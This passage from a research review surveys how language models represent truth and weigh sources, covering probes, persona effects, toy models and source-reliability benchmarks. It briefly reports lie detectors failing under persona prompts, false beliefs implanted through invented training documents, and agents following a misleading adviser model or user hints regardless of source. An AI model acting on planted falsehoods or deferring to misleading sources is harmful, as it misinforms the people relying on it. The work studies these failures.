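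The content of the conversations may matter more. By the end of the chakras conversation, the model's turns already include claims about chakras. Sturgeon's system prompt describes Darwin's style and the limits of his knowledge, but doesn't have him argue for the aether. Adding a few exchanges in which Darwin argues for it, then applying the same probe, would show whether this explains the difference.

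The choice of statements could also contribute. Before any conversation, Gemma was less accurate on chakras and consciousness than on general facts, so its signal for those topics may have been easier to reverse. The general questions don't test whether well-known facts resist role-play, because a character who claims to be a god and has views on chakras has no reason to think that sound travels through a vacuum. Testing this would require a character who disagrees with the well-known fact.

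Where the researchers read the activations seems to matter more. Sturgeon and colleagues applied their probe to a statement in a user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues applied theirs to the model's own answer. A model playing Darwin might represent the truth of a user's statement much as the ordinary assistant does, but still represent its own answers as true or false by Darwin's standards. Poulis and colleagues found that placing a question before a statement can rotate the truth direction by almost 90 degrees, and Tran's probe followed whatever answer the model was currently giving. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, report that many lie detectors fail on answers given under a persona prompt as short as "You are a staunch flat-earther", so it doesn't take a long conversation to make them fail.

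There is some evidence against this explanation. Sturgeon and colleagues repeated their measurements with the statements in the model's own turn, and the results didn't change much, so the difference is less likely to depend on whose turn it is. But the statements still weren't answers to anything, so answering a question might matter.

### Whether the facts are still there

A negative margin doesn't prove that the persona's belief has replaced the fact. Someone playing opposite day still knows that sound can't travel through a vacuum, and only says the reverse. Training on opposite-day examples therefore teaches the probe to ignore the expected answer, but in those examples the speaker's real opinion still agrees with the facts. The character in the chakras conversation believes what it says, so this is the first case where the speaker's opinion differs from the facts.

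Suppose the model writes two numbers at each answer: +1 or −1 for whether the answer is factually right, and +2 or −2 for whether the current speaker believes it. As with the toy probe for Dana's claims, training on answers where the two agree gives weights in the same proportion, 1 : 2. The scores are then:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker agrees with the facts | 1 + 4 = 5 | −1 − 4 = −5 | +10 |
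| Speaker believes the wrong answer | 1 − 4 = −3 | −1 + 4 = 3 | −6 |

The margin reverses although the model still writes the fact correctly. A second probe, trained on conversations in which speakers hold false beliefs, would find the first number if it existed. Lampinen and colleagues trained their main probes only on questions with no earlier conversation and on opposite day, so their results are consistent with both this explanation and the possibility that the model has overwritten the fact. The rapid swings in the argument show at least that the model can recover the other answer, perhaps from its weights or from earlier in the text.

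The best evidence that models represent a persona's beliefs separately from truth comes from prompting and light fine-tuning. In these settings, the truth signal moves little, the endorsement direction is at right angles to it, and the model gives up the character's false beliefs when challenged. The two signals pass two of the three tests of separateness, since both are readable and they dissociate on statements that are false but were widely believed in the character's time. Nobody has tested the third, isolation, by pushing activations along the endorsement direction while the model plays Darwin. If the signals are separate, this should change Darwin's answer about the aether without changing the answer the model gives as itself.

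Deeper training seems closer to overwriting what the model represents as true. After character training, Llama denied facts unknown in the persona's time 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. A retrained probe also gave lower scores to truths that people of the era would have rejected, relative to truths they accepted, but the original model's probe didn't confirm this.

Training can also change the truth signal without any role-play. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3 32B on about 12,000 invented documents each. Each copy's documents presented different motives as typical of people who use AI, such as helping others or exploiting them. In each copy, the claims it was trained on scored as truer than the alternatives along a truth direction fitted before this training on statements about cities and Spanish words. The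 result held when the researchers negated the claims. The documents stated the claims as established findings or took them for granted, so the copies had no character's opinion to separate from the facts. The original model may also have had no firm view of what most users want, which would make its beliefs about them easier to change than its belief that the Earth orbits the Sun.

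## Why training on text rewards tracking a speaker's truthfulness

Nobody labels the claims in a model's training text as true or false. The model only learns to predict the next word, and plenty of the text is wrong, so it isn't obvious why a truth direction should form at all. One explanation is that it begins as an estimate of the speaker. The argument has four steps:

1. Training text comes from many authors, and some of them are right more often than others.
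2. An author who is right about one thing tends to be right about others, so true claims tend to appear together, and so do false ones.
3. Judging an author's first claim therefore helps to predict whether the next one will be true, and so which words it will contain.
4. Training strengthens whatever improves prediction, so a model should come to represent how truthful the current author is.

Suppose half of all authors get nine claims in ten right and the other half get one in ten right. A reader who knows nothing about an author should give a claim a 0.5 probability of being true. After one true claim, the author has a 0.9 probability of being one of the accurate ones, so the probability that the next claim is true is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After one false claim, the probability that the next claim is true is only 0.18.

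The second step is the most doubtful, given Fricker's point that reliability varies by subject. If accuracy on one subject had no bearing on accuracy elsewhere, a true claim about opening hours wouldn't help predict what the same author says about vaccines. The third step also assumes that the model can estimate the author's reliability, from the style of the text or by checking a claim against what it has already learned.

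### Truthful and untruthful personas

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2024) proposed that models recognise truthful authors by features those authors share, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. They call these shared features a persona. The BBC and the New York Times could share a persona even if a model never speaks as either. No author is right about everything, so a model can only form a general notion of truth by linking authors who are right about different subjects.

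The first experiment by Joshi and colleagues used Alpaca, an early chat model, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A probe given only the question predicted whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of about 65 per cent. They infer that the model picks up a persona from the question, perhaps from its style or from a false assumption in it. The topic alone doesn't explain the result, since the probe beat chance within five of the six largest categories. But the probe may instead have detected how hard each question was for Alpaca.

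In the second experiment, they trained Alpaca further on either truthful or untruthful answers and tested it on unrelated questions. Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality can't tell a model whether one day's weather reflects the climate, so any improvement must come from something more general than the facts. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers:

| Further training | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
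|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| Truthful answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| Ordinary trivia | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |

The trivia row shows that practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain. However, "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, and a model could learn that without any notion of a truthful author. On the other set of misconceptions, truthful training added five points, within a margin of error of about ten. Untruthful training lowered the score there by 23 points, so the evidence that models generalise an untruthful persona is stronger than the evidence that they generalise a truthful one.

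The third experiment tested the second step of the argument directly. Joshi's team trained small models from scratch on equations, each starting with the name of its author. Every operator had a right and a wrong meaning. For example, 3 and 2 might make 5 under one meaning and 1 under the other. In one data set, two authors usually used the right meanings for all four operators and a third usually used the wrong ones. In the other, each of the three was right about only two operators, with little overlap. Both data sets also included four more authors who used only three of the operators, and the researchers tested which meaning the model predicted they would use for the fourth.

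After training on the first data set, the model predicted that the most truthful newcomer would be right about the fourth operator and the least truthful would be wrong. After training on the second, its predictions showed no clear pattern. It even predicted that the most truthful newcomer would be wrong, because the most similar author in its training data was wrong about that operator. So even a model trained on the right answer to everything learns to track truthfulness only if authors' accuracy carries over from one subject to another.

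Joshi and colleagues also probed the first of these models just before it gave an answer. For both truthful and untruthful authors, the probes recovered the right answer with 92 to 100 per cent accuracy and the wrong one with 79 to 96 per cent. Control probes for an unrelated operation reached less than 50 per cent. The model seems to compute both answers and use the author's identity to choose between them, so this small model represents the facts and the speaker separately. The design made this separation easy because a single token named the author, whereas a model reading ordinary text must usually infer what kind of person is writing.

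### Two facts and a hidden bit

Ravfogel and colleagues removed style and names altogether. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis is the second step of the argument, that true statements tend to appear with true ones and false with false. They built training data in which this pattern is the only clue to an author's truthfulness. Each sequence has the form x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are attributes, as in "the capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Every subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). A hidden bit T, which equals 1 with probability ρ, governs both facts:

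T = 1: y = g(x) and y′ = g(x′)

T = 0: y and y′ are independent random picks from all n attributes

T works like the stranger's reliability in Bovens and Hartmann's model.

A model pays a loss of −log₂ p when it gave probability p to the word that came next, so the lowest average loss it can reach is the entropy of the next word. If the model has memorised every correct attribute but ignores T, its best prediction for the last word is:

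P(y′ = g(x′)) = ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

P(y′ = a particular wrong attribute) = (1 − ρ)/n

Writing α for the first probability and β for the second, the average loss is

loss without T = −α log₂ α − (n − 1)β log₂ β

A model that knows T loses nothing when T is 1. When T is 0, all n attributes are equally likely, and it loses log₂ n:

loss with T = (1 − ρ) log₂ n

As n grows, α approaches ρ and (n − 1)β approaches 1 − ρ. The terms in log₂ n then cancel, leaving

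saving = H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

For ρ = 0.5 this is exactly 1 bit. For ρ = 0.99 it is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits. With 512 attributes, the number in the main experiments, the losses in bits are:

| ρ | Loss without T | Loss with T | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.49 | 4.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

When nearly all text is true, knowing T reduces the loss only slightly in absolute terms, but it still removes almost half of the remaining loss. The reduction would be the same if untruthful authors all repeated the same error about x′ instead of guessing at random, because a model that knew T would then have zero loss and one that didn't would have a loss of H₂(ρ).

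The model never sees T, but once it has memorised g(x), it can infer T by comparing y with g(x). If the two differ, T is 0, and if they match, T is almost certainly 1, since a random pick is right only once in 512 times.

### How the model compares memory with text

To see how this comparison works, Ravfogel and colleagues studied a one-layer model whose attention simply averages the tokens so far. After training, the subject x adds its recalled attribute to the average and subtracts itself. The stated attribute y adds the subject it belongs to and also subtracts itself. With equal weights, the first fact contributes

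(g(x) − y) + (subject of y − x)

If the text gives Paris as the capital of France, the recalled Paris cancels the stated one and the two mentions of France cancel, leaving nothing. If the text gives Rome, four terms remain: plus Paris, minus Rome, plus Italy and minus France.

Language models usually rescale each token's activations to a standard length, a step called layer normalisation. Leftovers add to the length before rescaling, so the other entries shrink more. Suppose the other entries have a squared length of 5 and each leftover adds 1. A true fact leaves no leftovers, so the total length is √5, or 2.24. A false one leaves four, so the length is √9, or 3. An entry of 1 present in both cases becomes 0.45 after the true fact and 0.33 after the false one, and a linear probe can detect that difference. The same shrinking lowers the model's confidence that Churchill was British. Ravfogel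 and colleagues proved that, without the rescaling, no linear probe could separate true from false at the stated attribute in this design.

"True" here means whatever attribute usually follows a subject in the training data. If most authors wrote that bulls hate red, the mechanism would mark that claim as true, so it doesn't distinguish facts from common opinion.

When the researchers let a one-layer model learn all its weights, with ρ at 0.99, training had two phases. Within 1,000 batches, the model had memorised the facts, and it predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even after a false first one. True and false sequences became linearly separable only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model began to lower its confidence after false statements. This order makes sense because the model has to learn the facts before it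 can detect statements that contradict them.

### From toy models to pretrained ones

Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on English sentences, and these models went through the same phases. Each run used only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so the runs don't show whether a text's accuracy on one subject changes a model's predictions about another, which was Fricker's concern.

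The researchers also tested Llama 3 8B, a model trained on ordinary text, on sentences about the languages people speak. After two false sentences, the model gave the correct language about 4.5 times less probability than after two true ones. Shifting its activations towards "true" tended to raise that probability. Both results would be expected if the model treats the false sentences as evidence about their author. But the researchers shifted the activations at every token in the layer, so the increase could come from a change in the model's estimate of the author's truthfulness or in its verdict on the individual sentences.

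Saved copies of Pythia 6.9B from different stages of training show a less clear sequence than the toy model. The probe classified the preceding statements as all true or all false. The last column shows how much more uncertain the model was after false statements, measured by the entropy of its prediction.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC | Extra uncertainty after false statements |
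|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

In Pythia, the truth signal started to form while the model was still memorising, perhaps because the model kept encountering new facts. The signal also built up gradually over many layers, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that layer normalisation created it. These results support the idea that models learn to track the truth of a passage, but not that they do so through the toy model's mechanism.

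### One signal or two

T describes the whole passage, while the match between y and g(x) concerns a single statement. A model trained on the two-fact sequences can rely on the match alone, because T can be inferred from it almost perfectly. The experiment shows how rewarding a model for estimating the speaker's truthfulness could produce a truth signal, but it can't show that the model represents this estimate separately from its judgment of the latest statement.

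When speakers are fallible, tracking a speaker's accuracy gives different predictions from relying on the latest claim alone. Suppose half of speakers are right nine times in ten and the other half one time in ten, and one speaker makes three true claims and then a false one. An accurate speaker produces this sequence with probability 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.0729, and an inaccurate one with probability 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0009. The speaker is therefore almost certainly accurate (probability 0.99), and the next claim is true with probability 0.89. A model that used only the latest claim would put that probability at 0.18.

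To predict such text well, a model needs to assess whether each claim is true so it can update its estimate of the author's truthfulness, and it needs that estimate to predict the next claim. The two are also separate in Dana's honest mistake, where a false claim should barely change her credibility. The tests on Llama and Pythia used contexts that were entirely true or entirely false, so they don't show whether those models have separate signals for the claim and the author or only one signal. Training the toy model on longer passages by fallible speakers would be a fairer test.

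### Whether false claims cluster in real text

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for evidence that real text follows the hypothesis in a collection of articles that labels each event by whether it happened. Of about 71,000 events with definite labels, 2.09 per cent were "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false with probability 0.0209², or 0.00044. The actual figure was 0.0009, about twice as high.

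This clustering is weak. If one event in an article is false, the chance that another is false rises from 2.1 to 4.3 per cent. Knowing whether the first event is false therefore gives about 0.0003 bits of information about whether the second is, compared with nearly 0.15 bits in the toy data at the same rate of falsehood. The benefit of tracking truthfulness could still add up over long documents and a very large training set.

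The labels are a more serious problem. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) explain in *MAVEN-FACT*, the paper that introduced the collection, that annotators judged each event only from the text. An event therefore counts as false when the article presents it as not having happened. "The army did not attack the town" contains a false event in this sense, though the sentence may be true. The false events that cluster in these articles are thus events the text denies, and a scrupulous author can write many denials.

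The second step of the argument therefore still lacks direct support from real text. It remains plausible, because an encyclopedia and a conspiracy site surely differ more in accuracy than two articles in the same collection do. Measuring the difference would require a corpus that records who made each claim and whether it is true.

### When every training sequence is true

The toy model presents another difficulty. If every training sequence is true (ρ = 1), knowing T does not improve prediction. Yet the one-layer model with fixed attention learned to separate true statements from false ones, even though it had never seen a false one.

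The fixed attention probably explains this. It mixes the recalled "Paris" into the prediction about Churchill, where it is only noise, and training removes that noise by making the stated "Paris" cancel it. In a false sequence, the stated answer doesn't match the recalled one, so the cancellation fails and what remains marks the sequence as false. A truth signal can therefore arise as a by-product of memory, without the model estimating how truthful the speaker is.

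When the model could also learn where to attend, it learned to ignore the first fact, and no truth signal formed at ρ = 1. A signal formed at 0.999, though later than at lower values. So in this more flexible model, the signal appeared only when some sequences were false and tracking T improved prediction. Large models are more like this version because they also learn where to attend. But keeping earlier facts available in large models is useful for many other reasons, so the by-product explanation is still possible for them.

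### Learning more from reliable sources

A model's estimate of a speaker's truthfulness could affect what it retains from training, as well as its predictions within one passage. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by fine-tuning Pythia 2.8B in two stages. They gave famous people random aliases and wrote "definitions" linking each alias to a name. Every definition began with one of two tags, meaningless strings of letters that stood for two sources.

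| Stage | Tag | Example definition | Questions and answers about the alias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable | xyz is Cleopatra | Fit Cleopatra: xyz was a queen |
| 1 | Unreliable | abc is Socrates | Don't fit Socrates: abc lived in the UK |
| 2 | Reliable | bgn is Darwin | None |
| 2 | Unreliable | qwe is Curie | None |

When answering questions after the second stage, the model treated bgn as Darwin more often than it treated qwe as Curie. The effect was small but appeared consistently over 20 runs with fresh tags and aliases. The model predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so it hadn't failed to learn the unreliable ones. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training in the first stage changed how the model learned in the second. The effect became noticeable at about a billion parameters and also appeared in Llama 2 7B.

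In one variation, the researchers separated a source's record from the truth of a particular definition by letting each tag be wrong about some aliases in the first stage. When the tags were 95 per cent dependable, the model gave more weight to the source's general record than to the evidence about the individual claim. It relied more on a wrong definition with the reliable tag than on a correct one with the unreliable tag, even though the training questions contradicted the wrong definition and supported the correct one.

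It is less clear that the model learned to trust the reliable source. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a brand-new tag than on those with the reliable one, so it may mainly have learned to discount the unreliable source. However, when the researchers merged the two stages, the model did better on definitions with the reliable tag than on those with the new one.

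They also trained a probe to identify the tag on an alias's definition while the model answered a question about that alias. The probe failed in the standard format, so the model probably doesn't look up a definition's source before deciding whether to use it. The researchers suspect that the difference arises earlier, during training. They found that the weight changes for learning a definition aligned more closely with those for answering questions about its alias when the definition was reliable. Learning a reliable definition would then also improve the answers. If so, a source's reliability can influence what a model learns without leaving a credibility signal that a probe could detect later.

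*Taken out of context* (Berglund et al., 2023) found a similar effect in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 invented chatbots, and the training data showed which outlet was right about 40 of them. For the other 20, the model had to recall a description. When TechNews had been right 100, 90 or 75 per cent of the time, the model gave TechNews's description in 98, 100 and 92 per cent of cases respectively. When the outlets were equally reliable, it did so in 60 per cent of cases. Early attempts to make the model act on the more reliable description, rather than repeat it, were inconclusive.

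*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both results as inference to an explanation, in which the model infers that a source is reliable from facts that fit its claims. This describes the behaviour well, but the failed probe provides no evidence that the model still represents that conclusion when it answers.

### Warnings that models read but don't learn from

Later experiments with more natural text suggest that the effect doesn't extend to ordinary warnings that a text is unreliable. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught models false facts by training them on invented documents. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes could not separate the most plausible of these falsehoods from statements the model already treated as true. Starting the documents with a disclaimer didn't prevent models from believing the claims.

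Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, went further and attached much fuller warnings. They trained Qwen3.5 397B on documents reporting, for example, that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, with several sentences before and after stating that the story was false. Averaged over six such claims, the share of answers that treated the claim as true changed as follows:

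| What the model received | Answers that treated the claim as true |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt, no training | 15.3% |

The last row shows that the model interpreted the warnings correctly when they were in its input, but they had almost no effect on what it learned. Labelling the claims as fiction didn't help either. A model mostly learned that a claim was false only when the denial was part of the claim itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win". Mayne and colleagues conclude that if models learn to weigh sources in pretraining, as the persona hypothesis and the work on tags suggest, the mechanism is weaker or less general than one might expect.

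The two sets of results are compatible. In the work on tags, thousands of questions in the first stage rewarded the model for treating the two sources differently. The documents with warnings about the Ed Sheeran story came with no such questions, and their text is the same whether or not the model stores the story as true. Mayne and colleagues confirmed this with a smaller Qwen model, which they pushed to deny a claim while it trained on the documents. Its loss on held-out documents was 1.12, the same as that of a model that believed the claim. When they stopped pushing and continued the training, the belief quickly returned.

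The derivation of H₂(ρ) has the same limit. It implies that training rewards a model for estimating a speaker's truthfulness only where that truthfulness affects the text that follows. In a small trial, Mayne's team tried to supply the missing reward by adding documents that plainly described the warned-about claims as false, and the results were mixed or negative.

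## How far models adjust to a source's reliability

Training on text creates some pressure for a model to estimate how reliable a speaker is, but the model may never use that estimate. A behavioral test keeps a claim fixed and changes only who makes it. Suppose a visitor thinks the museum opens at ten and Dana says nine. Her claim should shift the visitor's belief more if she has been right 19 times out of 20 than if she has been right 4 times out of 20. If a model's answer shifts equally in both cases, it may have no estimate of her reliability, or it may have one and not use it. Ignoring her record may also be reasonable, for instance if the text has already quoted the opening time posted on the museum's door.

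### News outlets with the wrong number

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, ran this kind of test on 13 models, using a benchmark called Learn2Discern. They asked each model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. Then they told the model that a named news outlet had given a figure, which was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, and asked the question again. The 132 outlets varied in popularity and reliability, and the researchers measured reliability with a score that combines several published sets of ratings. In the test, reliable outlets were no more likely than unreliable ones to give the right figure, so a model could favour them only because of their names.

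The benchmark compares two quantities:

update = |answer after − answer before|

improvement = |answer before − truth| − |claim − truth|

If the truth is 40, the model's answer is 50 and the outlet's claim is 20, the improvement is 10 − 20 = −10, because the claim is further from the truth than the model's answer. Source discernment is the rank correlation between the update and the outlet's reliability, and truth discernment is the rank correlation between the update and the improvement. Both should be well above zero.

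Across all models, updates correlated at 0.03 with the source's reliability and at 0.07 with popularity. Truth discernment ranged from −0.25 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 in GPT-5. Larger and newer models were better at discerning truth but no better at adjusting to a source's reliability.

A correlation across many questions can understate the effect of a source, because questions with much larger numerical answers produce larger updates whoever is speaking. But Ashkinaze and colleagues also compared outlets on the same question with the same multiplier. The more reliable outlet produced the larger update 51 or 52 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent, so differences between questions don't explain the result.

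The models' prior knowledge does not explain much of it either. In the 28 per cent of trials where the model was already right and kept its answer, there was no reason for the outlet to matter. But models changed their answers in about half of all trials, moving away from the truth more often (30 per cent of trials) than towards it (21 per cent).

The researchers had the models rate each outlet's reliability before updating, to test whether the models lacked an estimate or failed to use one. These ratings correlated at 0.41 with the reference scores, so the models had some information about the outlets' reliability. Under this prompt, updates correlated at 0.09 with the reference scores and at 0.46 with the models' own ratings. The models therefore rated many outlets inaccurately, and their updates only partly followed their ratings.

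The figure of 0.46 may overstate how much the models adjust to a source's reliability. If an outlet's reliability affected the update only through the model's rating, the correlation between the update and the reference scores should be roughly 0.41 × 0.46, or 0.19, which is twice the observed correlation. The model saw the claim as well as the outlet when it gave its rating, so it may have rated an outlet higher because the claimed figure looked plausible, and updated further for the same reason.

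The model has only the user's word that the outlet gave the figure, so a cautious reader might doubt the user instead of the outlet. For GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini, the researchers tried saying that a web search had confirmed the attribution and, in a separate test, presented the claim as a retrieved snippet. Neither change made much difference.

### Recognising the better source

The Learn2Discern results appeared in July 2026, but the newest model tested, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was more than three years old. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested several later models on invented scenarios that included each source's record, so the models didn't need to remember anything about real outlets.

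In one test, two observers disagree about a question with two possible answers. One observer was right in seven of eight earlier reports, and the other in four of eight. The researchers swapped the two records, changed nothing else, and measured how far the model's choices shifted towards the observer who now had the better record. In a separate request, they asked the model which observer had the better record.

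When there are two possible answers, an observer who is right half the time does no better than guessing, so their report carries no information. The other observer is right with probability 7/8. A model that has to choose between them should always side with the observer who has the better record, and swapping the records should change how often it sides with a given observer by 100 percentage points.

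| Model | Identifies the better record | Shift when the records change places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

This is the clearest case of a model having the relevant information and not using it. Still, the models at the bottom of the table were not choosing at random. GPT-5.4's choices shifted by 70 points depending on whether two reports came from separate observations or the same one, and separate observations are also a sound reason to believe the reports. Qwen3.5 27B's choices shifted by less than one point when the records were swapped, but by 44 points when the reports appeared in a different order, which is not a sound reason to believe one report over another.

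Zhang and colleagues then tried to make three Qwen models use the records without giving them any new evidence. In Qwen3.5 27B, restating the facts after the scenario raised the effect of exchanging the records from 1 to 26 points. Arranging the same facts by source did not raise it further, but adding a general rule about how to weigh evidence raised it to 64. Qwen3.6 27B reached 65 points. The 9-billion-parameter version stayed below one point throughout, although it had usually identified the better record. So the larger models could use a record they otherwise ignored, while the smaller one may not be able to.

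GPT-6 Sol scored perfectly, so models no longer all neglect a source's reliability. It might not do as well with real newspapers, because it would have to recall or infer how reliable they are.

### Institutions, repetition and hearsay

When a text gives no track record for a source, a reader has to judge the source by its type. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) examines this in 13 open models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025. The researchers wrote pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and products that disagreed on one detail, then attributed each table to an invented source. They measured how far the attributions changed the probability of each answer.

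Eleven of the 13 models ranked government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. Models also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, which fits the influence of popularity in Learn2Discern. Neither preference is unreasonable for unfamiliar sources. For example, a civil registry is probably more reliable about a person's date of birth than an anonymous account.

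It is harder to defend how these models responded to repetition. The researchers set a government agency against social media users and varied how the users' side appeared:

| The social media side | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 34 points |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 30 points |
| Two users, named together above a single table | 6 points |

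In the first two versions, all the models switched to the social media side. A second copy influenced them almost as much without a second user as with one, and a second user had little effect unless there was also a second copy. This is nearly the opposite of what someone who kept track of sources would do, which is to give weight to a second user and none to a second copy. Instructing the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preference.

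Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which source was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference matched the direction of the model's behaviour but was stronger. In 38, it was significantly in the opposite direction. A model's rating of a source therefore predicts only imperfectly how it will treat that source's claims.

The speaker is often unidentified. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) had models estimate the probability of a statement about an everyday scene, with and without an extra sentence that made it more or less likely. The extra sentence followed either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 model set-ups, estimates moved less in the expected direction after "Someone said that", by 2.0 to 8.9 points. GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates moved 25.3 points with the "learned" wording and 19.9 with the "someone said" wording,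 while Claude Sonnet 5.5's moved 22.0 and 18.9.

If a listener believes a speaker with probability t and otherwise ignores the report, hearsay should move the listener t times as far as established information. On that assumption, t would be 0.79 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.86 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. That is a lot of trust to place in a stranger, though it may be fair for remarks about everyday scenes, and it resembles the default trust that Reid defended. Jhang makes no claim about how far each sentence should move a reader, because the data set records only the direction.

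When the information became hearsay, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's movements that went in the wrong direction rose from 9.2 to 11.7 per cent. Simple discounting therefore doesn't completely describe the results, because it would make movements smaller without reversing any.

### Advice from a dog

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested sources that deserve no trust. They gave small reasoning models multiple-choice exam questions and added a line saying that a professor, a friend or a dog thought the answer was a particular letter. The models answered each question hundreds of times, which let the researchers estimate the probability p of that letter with and without the hint. They then measured how much the hint changed the letter's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

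A professor's hint raised the log-odds by 3.86 on average in Qwen 3.5 2B and by 3.42 in Gemma 4 E2B, a model of similar size. A dog's hint raised the log-odds by 2.40 and 2.08. A friend's hint had almost the same effect as a dog's. A shift of 2.40 would raise an answer's probability from 50 to 92 per cent.

The models may have been responding to the user rather than to the dog, since people rarely report a dog's views on an exam question unless they are joking or hinting at the answer. Another experiment made this explanation less plausible by replacing the dog with "an independent predictor" of stated accuracy. The prompt said that the predictor was right with probability r and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random.

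Bayes' rule gives the correct response. If the named letter is right, the predictor names it with probability r. If some other letter is right, it names this one with probability (1 − r)/3. Its prediction should therefore multiply the odds of the named letter by the ratio of the two, and the log-odds should change by

shift = log(3r/(1 − r))

This is zero at r = 25 per cent, where the predictor is only guessing, and negative below that. The models' average shifts were:

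| Stated accuracy | Correct shift | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | minus infinity | +2.00 | +1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +2.53 | +1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | +2.70 | +1.59 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +2.89 | +1.61 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 | +1.91 |

As a predictor's accuracy rises from 5 to 95 per cent, the correct shift towards its answer rises by 5.89. Qwen's shift rises by 1.46, a quarter of that, and Gemma's by 0.40, or 7 per cent. Both models seem to shift by a large fixed amount towards any suggested answer and adjust only weakly for the source's accuracy. A test that used only good sources would have missed this problem in Qwen, because its response to a predictor with 95 per cent accuracy is almost exactly right.

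The models can move away from an answer when a source explicitly rejects it. After "A professor thinks the answer is not (X)", the log-odds of (X) fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. A predictor that is never right also rules out the letter it names, but the models didn't make that inference, even though its stated accuracy had some effect.

Guo and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for agreeing with users during training could produce the fixed push. They trained a small model to answer artificial questions with hints from an informative source and an uninformative one, then rewarded it equally for following either. It began to follow the uninformative source too, although it still followed the informative one more. The explanation is therefore possible, but they couldn't check it in Qwen or Gemma because they hadn't observed those models' training. Both models are far smaller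 than the best current ones, and GPT-6 Sol's results suggest that some large models respond to a source's accuracy very differently.

### Advisers with a motive

A speaker with a good record may still want to mislead the listener. When Guo and colleagues replaced the dog with "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the average shift fell to 0.44 in both models, which would still raise an answer's probability from 50 to 61 per cent.

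If the malicious actor knows the right answer, naming a letter is evidence against that letter. But an actor who expects disbelief might name the right letter, so ignoring the hint is also defensible, though moving towards it isn't. The models' responses varied a lot around the average, and on some questions they moved away from the suggestion. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes rejected the hint because of the actor's intentions and sometimes treated it as an instruction.

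Robinson and colleagues tested six models from 2026 as agents on longer tasks. The agents had to find a safe download among infected websites, pick the best offer from listings that included a scam, or choose a code change that fixed a security hole. Another model, GPT-5, had the right answer and instructions either to help or to mislead. The agents were told only that its messages were suggestions from an external adviser, not whether it was meant to help or mislead. Misleading advice lowered their success rate by 41 percentage points on average, and helpful advice raised it by 20. For Claude Opus 4.8, misleading advice lowered the success rate by 75 points on the website task but only 10 on the code task.

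When the researchers asked the agents to rate the advised action from −1 to 1 before seeing its result, every model's average rating was positive for helpful advice and negative for misleading advice. The models seem to have had another estimate that they didn't use, but the averages don't show that an agent gave a low rating to the particular advice it then followed. Asking for a rating may also prompt an evaluation that the agent wouldn't otherwise have made. The study used only 24 tasks, four of them in the website environment that produced the largest drop.

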